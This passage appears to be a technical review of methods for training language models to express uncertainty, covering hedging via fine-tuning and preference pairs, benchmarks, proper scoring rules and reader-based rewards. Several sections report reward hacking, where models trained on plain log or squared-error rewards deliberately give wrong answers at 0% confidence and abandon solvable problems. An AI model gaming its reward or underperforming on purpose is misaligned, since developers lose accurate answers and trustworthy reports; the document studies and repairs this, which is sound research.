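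The method targets two faults. In uncertainty suppression, the model doesn't hedge claims it is likely to get wrong. In uncertainty misalignment, it hedges the wrong claims. For instance, it might say it isn't sure where Obama was born, then give a false date for his memoir without a hedge. In *UNCLE*, a follow-up benchmark, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both faults in ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted a fact as unknown to a model if it failed a short question about the fact five times out of five. They prompted the models to express uncertainty, but none hedged more than 6% of its unknown facts in long answers. Only 14% of GPT-4's hedges concerned unknown facts.

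### One paragraph, rewritten twice

Suppose that a model writes this paragraph, invented for illustration:

> Barack Obama is an American politician, born in Honolulu in 1961. He graduated from Columbia University and Harvard Law School, taught constitutional law at the University of Chicago and married Michelle Robinson in 1994. His memoir *Dreams from My Father* came out in 1993. He served in the Illinois Senate, entered the US Senate in 2003, became the 44th president and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010.

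GPT-4o splits the paragraph into twelve claims and compares each one with passages from Wikipedia or a Google search. It accepts eight and rejects the dates of the marriage, the memoir, the entry to the US Senate and the prize. It then rewrites the rejected claims using ten patterns such as "I am not sure when". The rewrite replaces the claim instead of weakening it, so the date 1993 no longer appears in the text.

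Too many hedges make a text hard to read, so Yang and colleagues limit them to a target share *a* of the claims in the finished text, which they set at 20%:

> False claims to hedge = the smaller of (*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)) × true claims and all false claims

With eight true claims, this allows two hedges. The finished text contains only the true claims and the hedged ones, so the other two false claims vanish. Finally, GPT-4o joins the claims into fluent prose, with instructions to keep them all and add nothing:

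> Barack Obama is an American politician, born in Honolulu in 1961. He graduated from Columbia University and Harvard Law School and taught constitutional law at the University of Chicago. I am not sure when his memoir *Dreams from My Father* came out. He served in the Illinois Senate and became the 44th president, and it is unclear when he won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The same procedure also produces a deliberately bad text, which keeps all the false claims and hedges true ones. The limit now allows one hedge for the four false claims, and the other seven true claims disappear:

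> Barack Obama married Michelle Robinson in 1994. His memoir *Dreams from My Father* came out in 1993. He entered the US Senate in 2003 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. I am not sure where he was born.

The rewriting introduces flaws. In one training example from Yang and colleagues, a biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand includes the phrase "some say she might have worked as a nurse", which attributes a doubtful claim to an invented source. In another, the text used as the good answer says it is unclear whether Leibniz contributed to physics and diplomacy, although he contributed to both and the original answer said so. When the fact-checker rejects true claims, training on the rewritten text teaches the model to doubt them.

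### Imitation, then preference pairs

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good texts, which addresses suppression by showing the model examples of hedging in long answers. Yang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 37,000 to 39,000 examples each. They adjusted only the parts of the model that they expected to affect how it expresses its knowledge, not the knowledge itself.

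Imitation alone can teach a model how often to hedge without teaching it which claims to hedge. Suppose a model gets dates like the memoir's right 60% of the time and can't tell which ones are right. Its training examples state the right dates plainly and hedge or omit the wrong ones. The model then learns to state about 60% of such dates plainly and to hedge or omit the rest, but the dates it states plainly are still right only about 60% of the time.

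The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), addresses misalignment. Each question supplies three pairs, and each model trained on almost 24,000 examples.

| Preferred text | Rejected text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Original | False claims hedged or removed |
| Original | Bad | True claims stated plainly |
| Good | Bad | Both |

The pairs differ in more than where the hedges appear. A model can move towards the good text by hedging its false claims or by leaving them out, and the training rewards both.

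### Results on three test sets

The tests used biographies of 500 people (Bios), 1,140 questions on 38 topics (LongFact), and 7,917 people and things that users had mentioned to chatbots (WildHallu). Factual accuracy is the share of the model's plainly stated claims that are true. Uncertain accuracy is the share of its hedges that are about things it doesn't know. Yang and colleagues turned each hedged claim into a short question and counted the hedge as justified if the model answered wrongly. They gave no credit for vague hedges, such as doubt about someone's "early life".

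The table compares the original model, a prompt that asks for uncertainty, SFT alone, and SFT followed by DPO.

| Model and test set | Factual accuracy: original | Prompt | SFT | SFT + DPO | Uncertain accuracy: prompt | SFT | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Bios | 38.8% | 43.6% | 54.5% | 65.4% | 76.6% | 77.1% | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B, LongFact | 86.2% | 88.5% | 88.6% | 91.3% | 29.9% | 43.5% | 54.6% |
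| Mistral 7B, WildHallu | 71.5% | 75.4% | 79.2% | 84.4% | 48.6% | 51.1% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bios | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.5% | 71.4% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 85.5% | 89.3% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 30.4% | 44.8% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, WildHallu | 74.4% | 78.7% | 78.9% | 86.0% | 45.8% | 44.6% | 52.8% |

The second stage, DPO, raised factual accuracy more than the first, SFT, in four of the six rows. SFT brought the larger gain for Mistral on Bios and WildHallu. DPO still works best after SFT. With DPO alone, Llama's factual accuracy on Bios was slightly higher, at 74.8%, but its uncertain accuracy dropped to 62.4%.

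Uncertain accuracy depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If Mistral hedged claims from its original answers at random, and failed the short questions as often as it got the claims wrong, it would score about 61% on Bios and 14% on LongFact. The 54.6% on LongFact is therefore a larger improvement over random hedging than the 80.7% on Bios. Neither figure measures how many false claims the model still states without a hedge.

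The training data came from the same three collections as the tests, so Yang and colleagues also tested the models on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers. Factual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 84.3% for Mistral and from 77.9% to 87.3% for Llama, and both models placed their hedges somewhat better than with a prompt. This is good evidence that the training carries over to new questions, but only to questions about facts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing summarization and translation.

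The other main limit of these methods is that hedging is binary. A model that is 60% sure an event happened in 1995 and a model with no idea both write "I am not sure when", and neither gives the reader its best guess. Yang and colleagues argue that binary hedges are easier for people to interpret. But they don't give a probability for each claim, so ECE and the Brier score aren't useful for evaluating them.

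### Where the false claims went

For Mistral, Yang and colleagues counted the claims in an average answer before and after both stages.

| Test set | True claims | False claims | Hedged claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bios | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 |

On Bios, the false claims fell by 21 while only six hedges appeared, so the model dropped most of those claims instead of hedging them. This helps the reader but has little to do with expressing uncertainty. On LongFact, the model lost more than twice as many true claims as false ones. For Llama, the published accuracies and error counts imply a larger loss there, from about 44 true claims per answer to 25. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves the amount of information, which is roughly true of answer length outside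 Bios but not of the number of true claims. Prompting could remove even more true claims. By the same calculation, it cut Mistral's true claims on LongFact to about 14.

Three raters judged answers to 100 questions and found those from the trained Mistral the most helpful, though slightly less fluent than the originals. Raising the target share of hedges to 60% made the answers less helpful and less fluent. However, the raters saw the true, false and hedged claims highlighted, which ordinary readers don't, and their instructions tied helpfulness to the balance of the three.

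The UNCLE benchmark reveals omissions because each request lists the facts to cover, such as a film's director, release date and running time. It contains about 4,000 such requests in five domains, with a known answer for every item. After training with the LoGU recipe, Llama 3 8B hedged 41% of unknown facts, up from 1%, but correctly stated only 58% of known facts, down from 82%. Overall, it handled 51.1% of the items properly, up from 50.7%. Mistral improved more, from 46.9% to 52.0%. These results are much weaker than those on the three original test sets, probably because a model gains less from dropping claims when the request specifies them.

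UNCLE may be too harsh on hedging. It counts a fact as known if the model gets it right once in five attempts, so a reasonable hedge on a fact the model got right only once counts as an error. The benchmark also shows that learning to hedge transfers from long answers to short ones but not the reverse. Llama trained on long answers hedged 71% of unknown facts in short answers, but Llama trained on short answers hedged only 13% in long ones.

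### Fact-checks or sample agreement

Fact-checks and sample agreement can give the same claim different labels. If all twenty samples date a memoir to 1993 but the fact-checker rejects that date, the model learns to hedge a claim it makes consistently. If only three of twenty samples give 1995, and the fact-checker checks one of those and accepts the date, the model learns to state a guess as a fact. Summary distillation and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning avoid both problems by taking their labels from sample agreement.

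*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) examines a related problem in models trained to answer "I don't know" to questions they got wrong. In Llama 3 8B's internal representations, these questions overlapped with the ones it had answered correctly. Similar questions therefore had conflicting training labels, which the paper identifies as a cause of refusals to answer questions the model could get right.

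Fact-checks of a model's own answers capture something about that particular model. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama on fact-checked answers from Mistral instead of its own, factual and uncertain accuracy after DPO were two to four points lower on all three test sets. A developer who switches to another model should therefore redo the fact-checking on the new model's answers.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison on new topics in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, with a small added component, to output a confidence number before it answers a short question. The labels were either agreement among twenty samples or the share of correct answers. The table shows AUROC, averaged over five datasets the model had trained on and five new ones.

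| Training labels | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement on about 560,000 questions | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Correctness on 1,000 questions | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Sample agreement, then correctness on 1,000 questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Correctness on about 560,000 questions | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Training on a thousand correctness labels gave better results on average than training on more than half a million agreement labels. Agreement labels did better on two of the new datasets, however, and the average gap came mainly from two others. Using both kinds of label came close to the result of checking everything. On MMLU, whose multiple-choice format differs from the training questions, training that started with agreement labels beat training on correctness labels alone, even when all 560,000 correctness labels were used. Ni and colleagues attribute this to internal signals that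 generalize better than labels tied to a task. But correctness labels may also help beyond the training topics. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), confidence learned from a fairly small number of them carried over to new subjects, new formats and even the answers of other models.

For long answers, the evidence leans towards filtering training text by the model's own beliefs rather than a fact-checker's verdicts. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports experiments in which 7B models trained on biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions they had written themselves, with doubtful claims removed. Either a fact-checker or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, chose which claims to remove. When Mistral and Llama 2 trained on one kind of text and wrote another, the probe led to more accurate answers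 than the fact-checker in 11 of 12 comparisons, usually by less than three points.

This only weakly supports sample agreement, because the probe learned from a fact-checker's verdicts on a few hundred topics. The claims that only the probe accepted were also less detailed, which may explain part of the gain. An earlier study, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), used DPO on pairs of answers ranked either by a fact-checker or by the model's own confidence. Both ranking methods reduced errors. Neither study trained models to hedge.

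Yang and colleagues compared fact-checking with agreement between repeated answers as ways to choose which claims to hedge, but did not train a model on agreement. Instead, they had GPT-4 hedge the 10% of Mistral's claims with the highest semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning. On Bios, 83.1% of these hedges were justified, slightly more than after LoGU training. The figure was 36.3% on LongFact, against 54.6% for the trained model, and 53.1% on WildHallu, against 61.8%. Comparing repeated answers seems to identify doubtful claims well where the model is often wrong, as in biographies of obscure people, and less well where errors are rare.

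A label can also combine sample agreement with measured accuracy. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) groups questions by sample agreement, measures each group's accuracy and uses that accuracy, with a little random noise, as the target confidence. If unanimous answers are right 80% of the time, they all get a target of about 80%. This corrects the overconfidence of unanimous samples on average, but wrong unanimous answers still get about the same target as right ones.

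## Choosing a reward for the confidence on one claim

A fact-checker's verdict on a claim is usually true or false, not a probability such as 70%. Reinforcement learning can still teach a model graded confidence from such verdicts. The reward depends on the stated confidence and the verdict, and over thousands of claims the model learns which confidence gets the highest reward on average. The reward formula determines whether that confidence is honest. Some plausible formulas teach a model to exaggerate its confidence or to make false claims on purpose.

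Let *q* be the chance that a claim is true, as far as the model can tell. As in the Brier score, *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is the verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. The reward can use *p* and *y* but not *q*, which nobody can observe. A reward formula is a proper scoring rule if the expected reward is highest when the model states *p* = *q*.

### Three formulas for a claim that is 70% likely

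Suppose the model writes that *Dreams from My Father* came out in 1995, and has a 70% chance of being right. The squared-error rule, which is the Brier score turned into a reward, pays 1 − (*y* − *p*)². A true claim earns 1 − (1 − *p*)² and a false one 1 − *p*², so on average:

> Expected reward = 1 − *q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, stating 70% gives an expected reward of 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, while stating 100% gives 0.70.

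The log rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, which is ln *p* for a true claim and ln(1 − *p*) for a false one:

> Expected reward = *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The expected reward changes with *p* at the rate *q* ÷ *p* − (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*). This rate is positive when *p* is below *q*, zero at *p* = *q* and negative when *p* is above *q*, so the model again gets the highest expected reward by stating its confidence honestly.

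An absolute-error rule, 1 − |*y* − *p*|, looks just as natural. It pays *p* for a true claim and 1 − *p* for a false one:

> Expected reward = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*p*

The expected reward is a straight line in *p*, so its highest point is always at one end. For the memoir's date, stating the honest confidence gives 0.58, while stating 100% gives 0.70. If a claim is more likely false than true, the line slopes down and the best confidence is 0. A model trained on this rule learns to state only 100% or 0%.

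| Stated confidence when the claim is 70% likely | Squared error | Log | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.79** | **−0.61** | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.70 | minus infinity | **0.70** |

The problem comes from combining an absolute gap with a yes-or-no verdict. The faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues also uses an absolute gap, but it compares the confidence expressed by the wording with a share of samples. If that share is 0.7, a confidence of 0.7 gets the best score.

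Unlike squared error, the log rule penalizes a mistake of a given size more heavily near the ends of the scale. Stating 59% for a claim that is 50% likely and stating 99% for one that is 90% likely are both nine points too high, and squared error adds the same expected penalty for each. The log rule adds about nine times as much for the 99%. It also gives an infinite penalty for a false claim stated at 100%, so developers who use it have to cap the stated confidence. Band and colleagues also use the log rule, but they apply it to the forecasts of someone who has read the text.

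A proper scoring rule can also be used as a fine-tuning loss. *ConfTuner* (2025) averages the squared errors of all the confidences the model could state, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The paper proves that this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the available number closest to its true chance of being right.

### Why calibration alone rewards false claims

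Under the squared-error rule, an honest model earns 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is 1 whether the claim is certainly true or certainly false. "Barack Obama was born in Paris (0%)" therefore earns as much as "Barack Obama is an American politician (100%)". Giving an honest 70% for the memoir's date earns only 0.79 on average, so the model would earn more by writing that the book came out in 1820 and adding 0%. The log rule has the same fault, since an honest model earns 0 on claims that are certainly true or certainly false and less than 0 on all others.

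The fault matters only when training can change the claims as well as the confidences. Zhang and colleagues built their DPO pairs from identical sentences, so a model gains nothing there by writing something false. But when the model writes its own answers and the reward covers only the confidence, the easiest way to get a perfect score is to make deliberate errors.

### What the confidence is worth to a reader

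One way to find a better formula is to work out what a reader gains from the stated confidence. Suppose a reader acts on a claim only if its stated confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. Acting then gains the reader *y* − *t*, where *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An editor with a threshold of 0.8 gains 0.2 by printing a correct date and loses 0.8 by printing a wrong one, so the editor gains on average from printing only if the date is more than 80% likely to be right.

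The developer doesn't know the reader's threshold, but can average over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Readers with thresholds below *p* act and the others gain nothing:

> Average gain = the sum of (*y* − *t*) over all thresholds *t* from 0 to *p* = *yp* − *p*²/2

For a claim that is true with probability *q*, the expected gain is *qp* − *p*²/2. Its derivative in *p* is *q* − *p*, so it peaks at *p* = *q*, where it equals *q*²/2. This maximum rises from 0 for a certainly false claim to 0.5 for a certainly true one. The gain for the book from 1820 is now zero, and the expected gain for the honest 70% on the date is 0.245. Claiming certainty about the date lowers this to 0.20, because readers with thresholds between 0.7 and 1 act when they shouldn't.

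Doubling the formula gives 2*yp* − *p*² = *y* − (*y* − *p*)², which is one point for a true claim minus the squared error. Wu and colleagues reached this reward through the threshold argument. They first tried to train the model to make the reader's decision itself. They put a random threshold *t* in each training prompt and gave one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Their 4B model's behavior hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. With the averaged reward, the model only has to state a confidence, and software can apply any threshold afterwards.

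Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from the other end and ask how large the payment for a true claim has to be. Their proof leads to a simple check for any proper rule. Write *T*(*p*) for the reward of a true claim and *F*(*p*) for that of a false one:

> Honest expected reward = *q* × *T*(*q*) + (1 − *q*) × *F*(*q*)

When the probability *q* that a claim is true rises slightly, the honest confidence *p* rises with it. The change in *p* has no first-order effect on the expected reward, which is already at its peak when *p* = *q*. The expected reward for honest confidence therefore grows at the rate *T*(*q*) − *F*(*q*), the reward for a true claim minus the reward for a false one at that confidence. Under a proper rule, *T* rises with confidence and *F* falls, so this gap is smallest at a confidence of 0. If a true claim at 0% gets at least as much reward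 as a false claim at 0%, claims that are more likely to be true always have a higher expected reward.

The squared-error rule alone fails the check because, at 0% confidence, a true claim gets a reward of 0 and a false one gets 1. Adding one point for a true claim makes the two rewards equal, which is just enough to pass. The log rule gives a true claim at 0% a reward of minus infinity, and no finite bonus can make up for that.

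### Training with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward by training Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of these paragraphs, so the text often lacked facts needed for the answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and the averages over six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

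| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model that supplies the confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

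After training for correctness only, the ECE equals the error rate on HotpotQA and the other datasets, and the AUROC is at chance. A model that states about 100% confidence for every answer would produce the same results. The combined reward removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE was still large at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

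The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its doubts, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis, which more than halved the length of its output. In a separate experiment on mathematics, they first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of good analyses. This model had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

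Later work has built on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds a confidence that the model states during its reasoning. Wang and colleagues combined the reward with their method of spreading 100% over several possible answers, and gave −1 to any answer whose probabilities didn't add up to 100%. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.318 after training with one confidence and 0.180 after training with the whole distribution, and its accuracy was almost the same in both cases. Its ECE was 0.202 with the distribution prompt and no training, so in this test the format mattered more than the reward.

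GRPO can also undermine a proper reward, because the standard version divides each answer's advantage over the group by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose all the answers in a group make the same claim, with confidences around 90%. The squared errors are small and close together if the claim is true, and large and widely spread if it is false. After the division, the update that lowers confidence when the claim is false is no larger than the update that raises it when the claim is true. Confidence in a claim that is 70% likely to be true therefore drifts towards 100%, as it does under the absolute-error rule. Damani and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both leave the division out.

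### What happens without the repair

Tan, Lin and colleagues compared the formulas directly in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 3B on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA, and repeated part of the work with Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The table shows Qwen2.5's accuracy on three groups of questions. The third column gives the chance of success below which a model would get a higher reward by failing on purpose and stating 0% confidence.

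| Reward for a true answer | Reward for a false answer | Failing pays below | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA with missing text, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | never | 32.3% | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| ln *p* | ln(1 − *p*) | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| −(1 − *p*)² | −*p*² | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 + ln *p* | ln(1 − *p*) | 65% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| 1 − 2(1 − *p*)² | −2*p*² | 50% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 23.2% |
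| 1 + 0.19 ln *p* | 0.19 ln(1 − *p*) | never in the allowed range | 31.4% | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| 1 − (1 − *p*)² | −*p*² | never | 31.2% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| *p* | *p* + ln(1 − *p*) | never | 31.7% | 22.6% | 40.0% |

Under the plain log and squared-error rewards, accuracy was between 0.0000 and 0.0003 on all ten groups of questions in the comparison. Tan, Lin and colleagues attribute this to what they call confidence reward hacking, in which the model answers wrongly because a wrong answer given with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

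Their explanation holds up. On easy BigMath problems, the model's accuracy was 0.03% with the plain squared-error reward, and adding one point for correctness, with no other change, raised it to 95.3%. The log rule also works once its weight is small enough, so the formula isn't too unstable to train on. In some runs the model ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. "Hacking" is a harsh word for that reply, which would be right for a question that nobody could answer, but the model also stopped solving easy problems that it could have solved.

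The theory only partly predicts the harm done by the two rewards that give too little credit for correctness. On HotpotQA with missing text, accuracy fell most on the hardest questions, as expected if the model gives up where it is unlikely to succeed. On DeepMath, the model gave up on everything, including easy problems that it solves 53% of the time under the correctness reward. On BigMath, doubling the squared error barely reduced accuracy. Averages may hide some of the effect, because a model loses no accuracy by giving up on questions it would have got wrong anyway. The calculation shows which rewards let a model benefit from failing deliberately, but Tan, Lin and colleagues leave open when a model will do so.

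A small log weight works because the software never records a confidence below about 0.5%, so the log term's infinite penalty never applies. With a weight of 0.19, failing on purpose would increase the reward only at confidences below that limit. However, the small weight weakens the incentive to state the right confidence.

The reward in the last row of the table passes the check at 0%, yet accuracy on DeepMath was 17 points lower than with the correctness reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues describe the accuracies of all the safe rewards as largely similar, which doesn't fit this result. Accuracy may have been lower because this reward gives little extra for improving on hard problems. At a 40% chance of success, one more percentage point adds 0.010 to the expected reward under correctness-only training, 0.008 under the combined squared-error reward and 0.005 under the one in the last row.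 At a 10% chance, the gains are 0.010, 0.002 and 0.001. Every reward for honest confidence in the table has some of this weakness, because the same improvement adds less to the expected reward when the chance of success is low.

### Penalties for stating too much or too little

The threshold argument also explains how these rewards differ. A developer can give some readers more weight than others:

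> Reward = the sum of *w*(*t*) × (*y* − *t*) over all thresholds *t* from 0 to *p*

Equal weights give the squared-error version. A weight of 1 ÷ (1 − *t*), which favours cautious readers who act only on near-certain claims, gives the reward in the last row of the table. Tan, Lin and colleagues take that reward from *BAS* (2026) and call it a Brier-log hybrid, because it resembles squared error at low confidence and the log rule at high confidence. They also define two adjustable families: Overconfidence-*k*, with weights proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + *kt*), favours readers who act on weak evidence, and Underconfidence-*k*, with weights proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + *k*(1 − *t*)), favours cautious ones. As *k* grows, the first family approaches the plain correctness reward, which suits a reader who acts on every claim regardless of its confidence.

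The next table, calculated from the published formulas, shows how much expected reward a model loses when its stated confidence is off by 20 points on a claim that is 70% likely to be true. Under each reward, a true claim stated with 100% confidence earns 1 and a false claim stated with 0% confidence earns 0.

| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
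| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The trained models mostly followed this order. Models trained with the correctness-only reward were the most overconfident, and those trained with Overconfidence-1000 were slightly less so. On BigMath, both the squared-error version and the hybrid produced well-calibrated confidence. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many answers had the wrong format.

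Tan, Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the lopsided penalties, which encourage a model to err on the side with the smaller penalty when it is unsure how likely it is to be right. That can't be the whole explanation. If a model can't tell whether a claim is 60% or 80% likely to be true, and both are equally plausible, its best answer under any proper rule is still 70%, because the expected reward is the average of the two cases. Lopsided penalties matter when training hasn't yet brought the model to its best answer. The size of the penalties may matter more. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes both mistakes so lightly that an initially overconfident model has little incentive to change.

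For most uses, correctness minus squared error is the sensible default, since it reduces accuracy only slightly and penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally. The hybrid suits readers for whom a confident error would be very harmful, if the model stays accurate on hard questions in the developer's own tests.

In all of these experiments, each answer had one confidence, and the scorer marked the answer as entirely right or entirely wrong. In a biography, the model also chooses which claims to make and how many. Under the repaired reward, an honest claim never gets a reward below 0, so adding up the rewards of all claims would reward a model for padding the text with safe facts.

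## Rewarding text that helps a reader forecast correctly

Training can also reward a whole text instead of each claim in it. In the method Band and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2024, a reader sees a paragraph, gets a question on its topic, and says how likely each possible answer is. The model's reward rises with the probability the reader puts on the true answer. Padding the paragraph with safe facts therefore doesn't raise the reward, and training doesn't require splitting the text into claims.

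### Calibration relative to a reader

A person reads a generated biography of Obama and is later asked when *Dreams from My Father* came out. From the text alone, they might put 60% on 1993, 30% on 1995 and 10% on 1996. Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if, over many questions, its texts lead the reader to calibrated forecasts of this kind. This depends on the reader as well as the model. If claims that open with "I believe" are right 75% of the time, the text is calibrated for someone who takes the phrase to mean 75%, but overconfident for someone who takes it to mean 90%.

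Calibrated forecasts help people decide because they show in advance how large a penalty a decision is likely to bring. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, "I don't know" has a penalty of 0.2 and a right answer has none. Answering is then the better choice only when the most likely answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. If a text makes its reader 95% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time, the reader answers every question, expecting an average penalty of 0.05 but receiving 0.40. If the text instead left the reader 60% sure of those answers, they would say "I don't know" and receive a penalty of 0.20 each time.

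Zhao and colleagues (2021) proved that calibrated forecasts let a person correctly estimate a decision rule's average loss before seeing any outcomes. They also proved that acting as if the forecasts were the true probabilities gives an average loss no higher than any other way of using them. Band and colleagues extend these results to generated text. How many decisions the results cover depends on how much of the forecast is calibrated.

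| What is calibrated | Decisions covered |
|---|---|
| The whole forecast, with all its probabilities together | Any decision based on the forecast |
| The probability of each answer, taken separately | Decisions that depend on whether one particular answer is true |
| The probability of the favourite answer only | Whether to give that answer or say "I don't know" |

A doctor might read a case report and forecast condition A at 60%, B at 30% and C at 10%. If B is often fatal when untreated, the doctor needs the 30% to be accurate, and calibrating only the most likely answer doesn't ensure that.

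These guarantees compare different uses of the same forecasts, so they don't make the forecasts informative. In the example with the costs, a text that always leaves the reader 60% sure leads to a loss of 0.20 per question. A text that leaves them 90% sure on half the questions and 30% sure on the other half can be just as well calibrated, with the same 60% of answers right, but its better discrimination lowers the loss to 0.15.

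### From a trivia question to a reward

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia with known answers. Training began with summary distillation, which taught the model to write paragraphs with confidence statements. The reinforcement learning that followed, which they call decision-based, repeats these steps:

1. A language model turns a trivia question into an open request. A question about a novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea becomes a request for a paragraph about that novel.
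2. The model in training writes a paragraph.
3. A small model, RedPajama 3B, reads the paragraph and lists every answer it offers to the original question.
4. A second model, based on Llama 2 7B, gives each listed answer a probability according to the paragraph. Answers not on the list get zero.
5. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, with two penalties.

The two models in steps 3 and 4 form a surrogate reader. They learned from forecasts that Claude 2 made for about 20,000 questions, under instructions not to use its own knowledge of the answers. Training ran for 1,500 rounds of 512 paragraphs each, so calling Claude for all 768,000 paragraphs would have been expensive. Band and colleagues argue that the surrogate is good enough because a paragraph that gives its candidate answers with percentages isn't hard to read.

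Suppose the question is when Obama's memoir came out, and the true answer is 1995. The table shows the log score for four paragraphs that lead the surrogate reader to different forecasts.

| Forecast after reading | Probability of 1995 | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 for certain | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1993 (60%), 1995 (30%), 1996 (10%) | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| 1993 (97%), 1995 (3%) | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| 1993 for certain | 0 | −9.21 |

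The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the software treats any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which gives the −9.21. If the model's actual probabilities for the three years are 60%, 30% and 10%, stating them gives an average score of −0.90. Stating 97% for 1993 and 3% for 1995 gives an average of −1.99, and stating 1993 without a hedge gives −3.68.

A plain log reward on a single stated confidence taught models to give false answers with 0% confidence. That strategy fails when the reward is based on a reader's forecast. If the paragraph dates the book to 1820 and adds "0%", the reader assigns no probability to the correct date, 1995, and the score is −9.21. The reward depends on the probability the reader gives the true answer, whichever claims the model chose to make, so the model gains from both knowledge and honest doubt.

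The first penalty deals with a weakness of the surrogate reader, which rates each candidate separately. A paragraph that called both 1993 and 1995 certain could get a probability of 1 for each and so a perfect log score. The full formula therefore takes off five points for every unit by which the probabilities miss a total of 1:

> Reward = ln(probability of the true answer) − 5 × |1 − sum of all probabilities| + 5

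The paragraph with two certain dates loses five points. Any weight above 1 would keep the rule proper, because inflating the probabilities to a total of *S* raises the logarithm by ln *S*, which is less than *S* − 1. Band and colleagues found that adding 5 to every reward reduced reward hacking, although a constant doesn't change which paragraph scores best.

The second penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so it doesn't learn to exploit the surrogate reader's mistakes. It is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the paragraph has become since the start of this stage. A paragraph that is now 22,000 times as likely loses one point.

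The log score is highest when the reader's forecast equals the true distribution of answers. A trivia question has one right answer, so reaching that maximum would require a model that always knows it. Band and colleagues acknowledge that below the maximum, a proper score doesn't guarantee even the weaker kinds of calibration in the first table. They rely on experience with other classifiers, where training on such scores has usually produced something close to calibration.

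### Results with simulated and human readers

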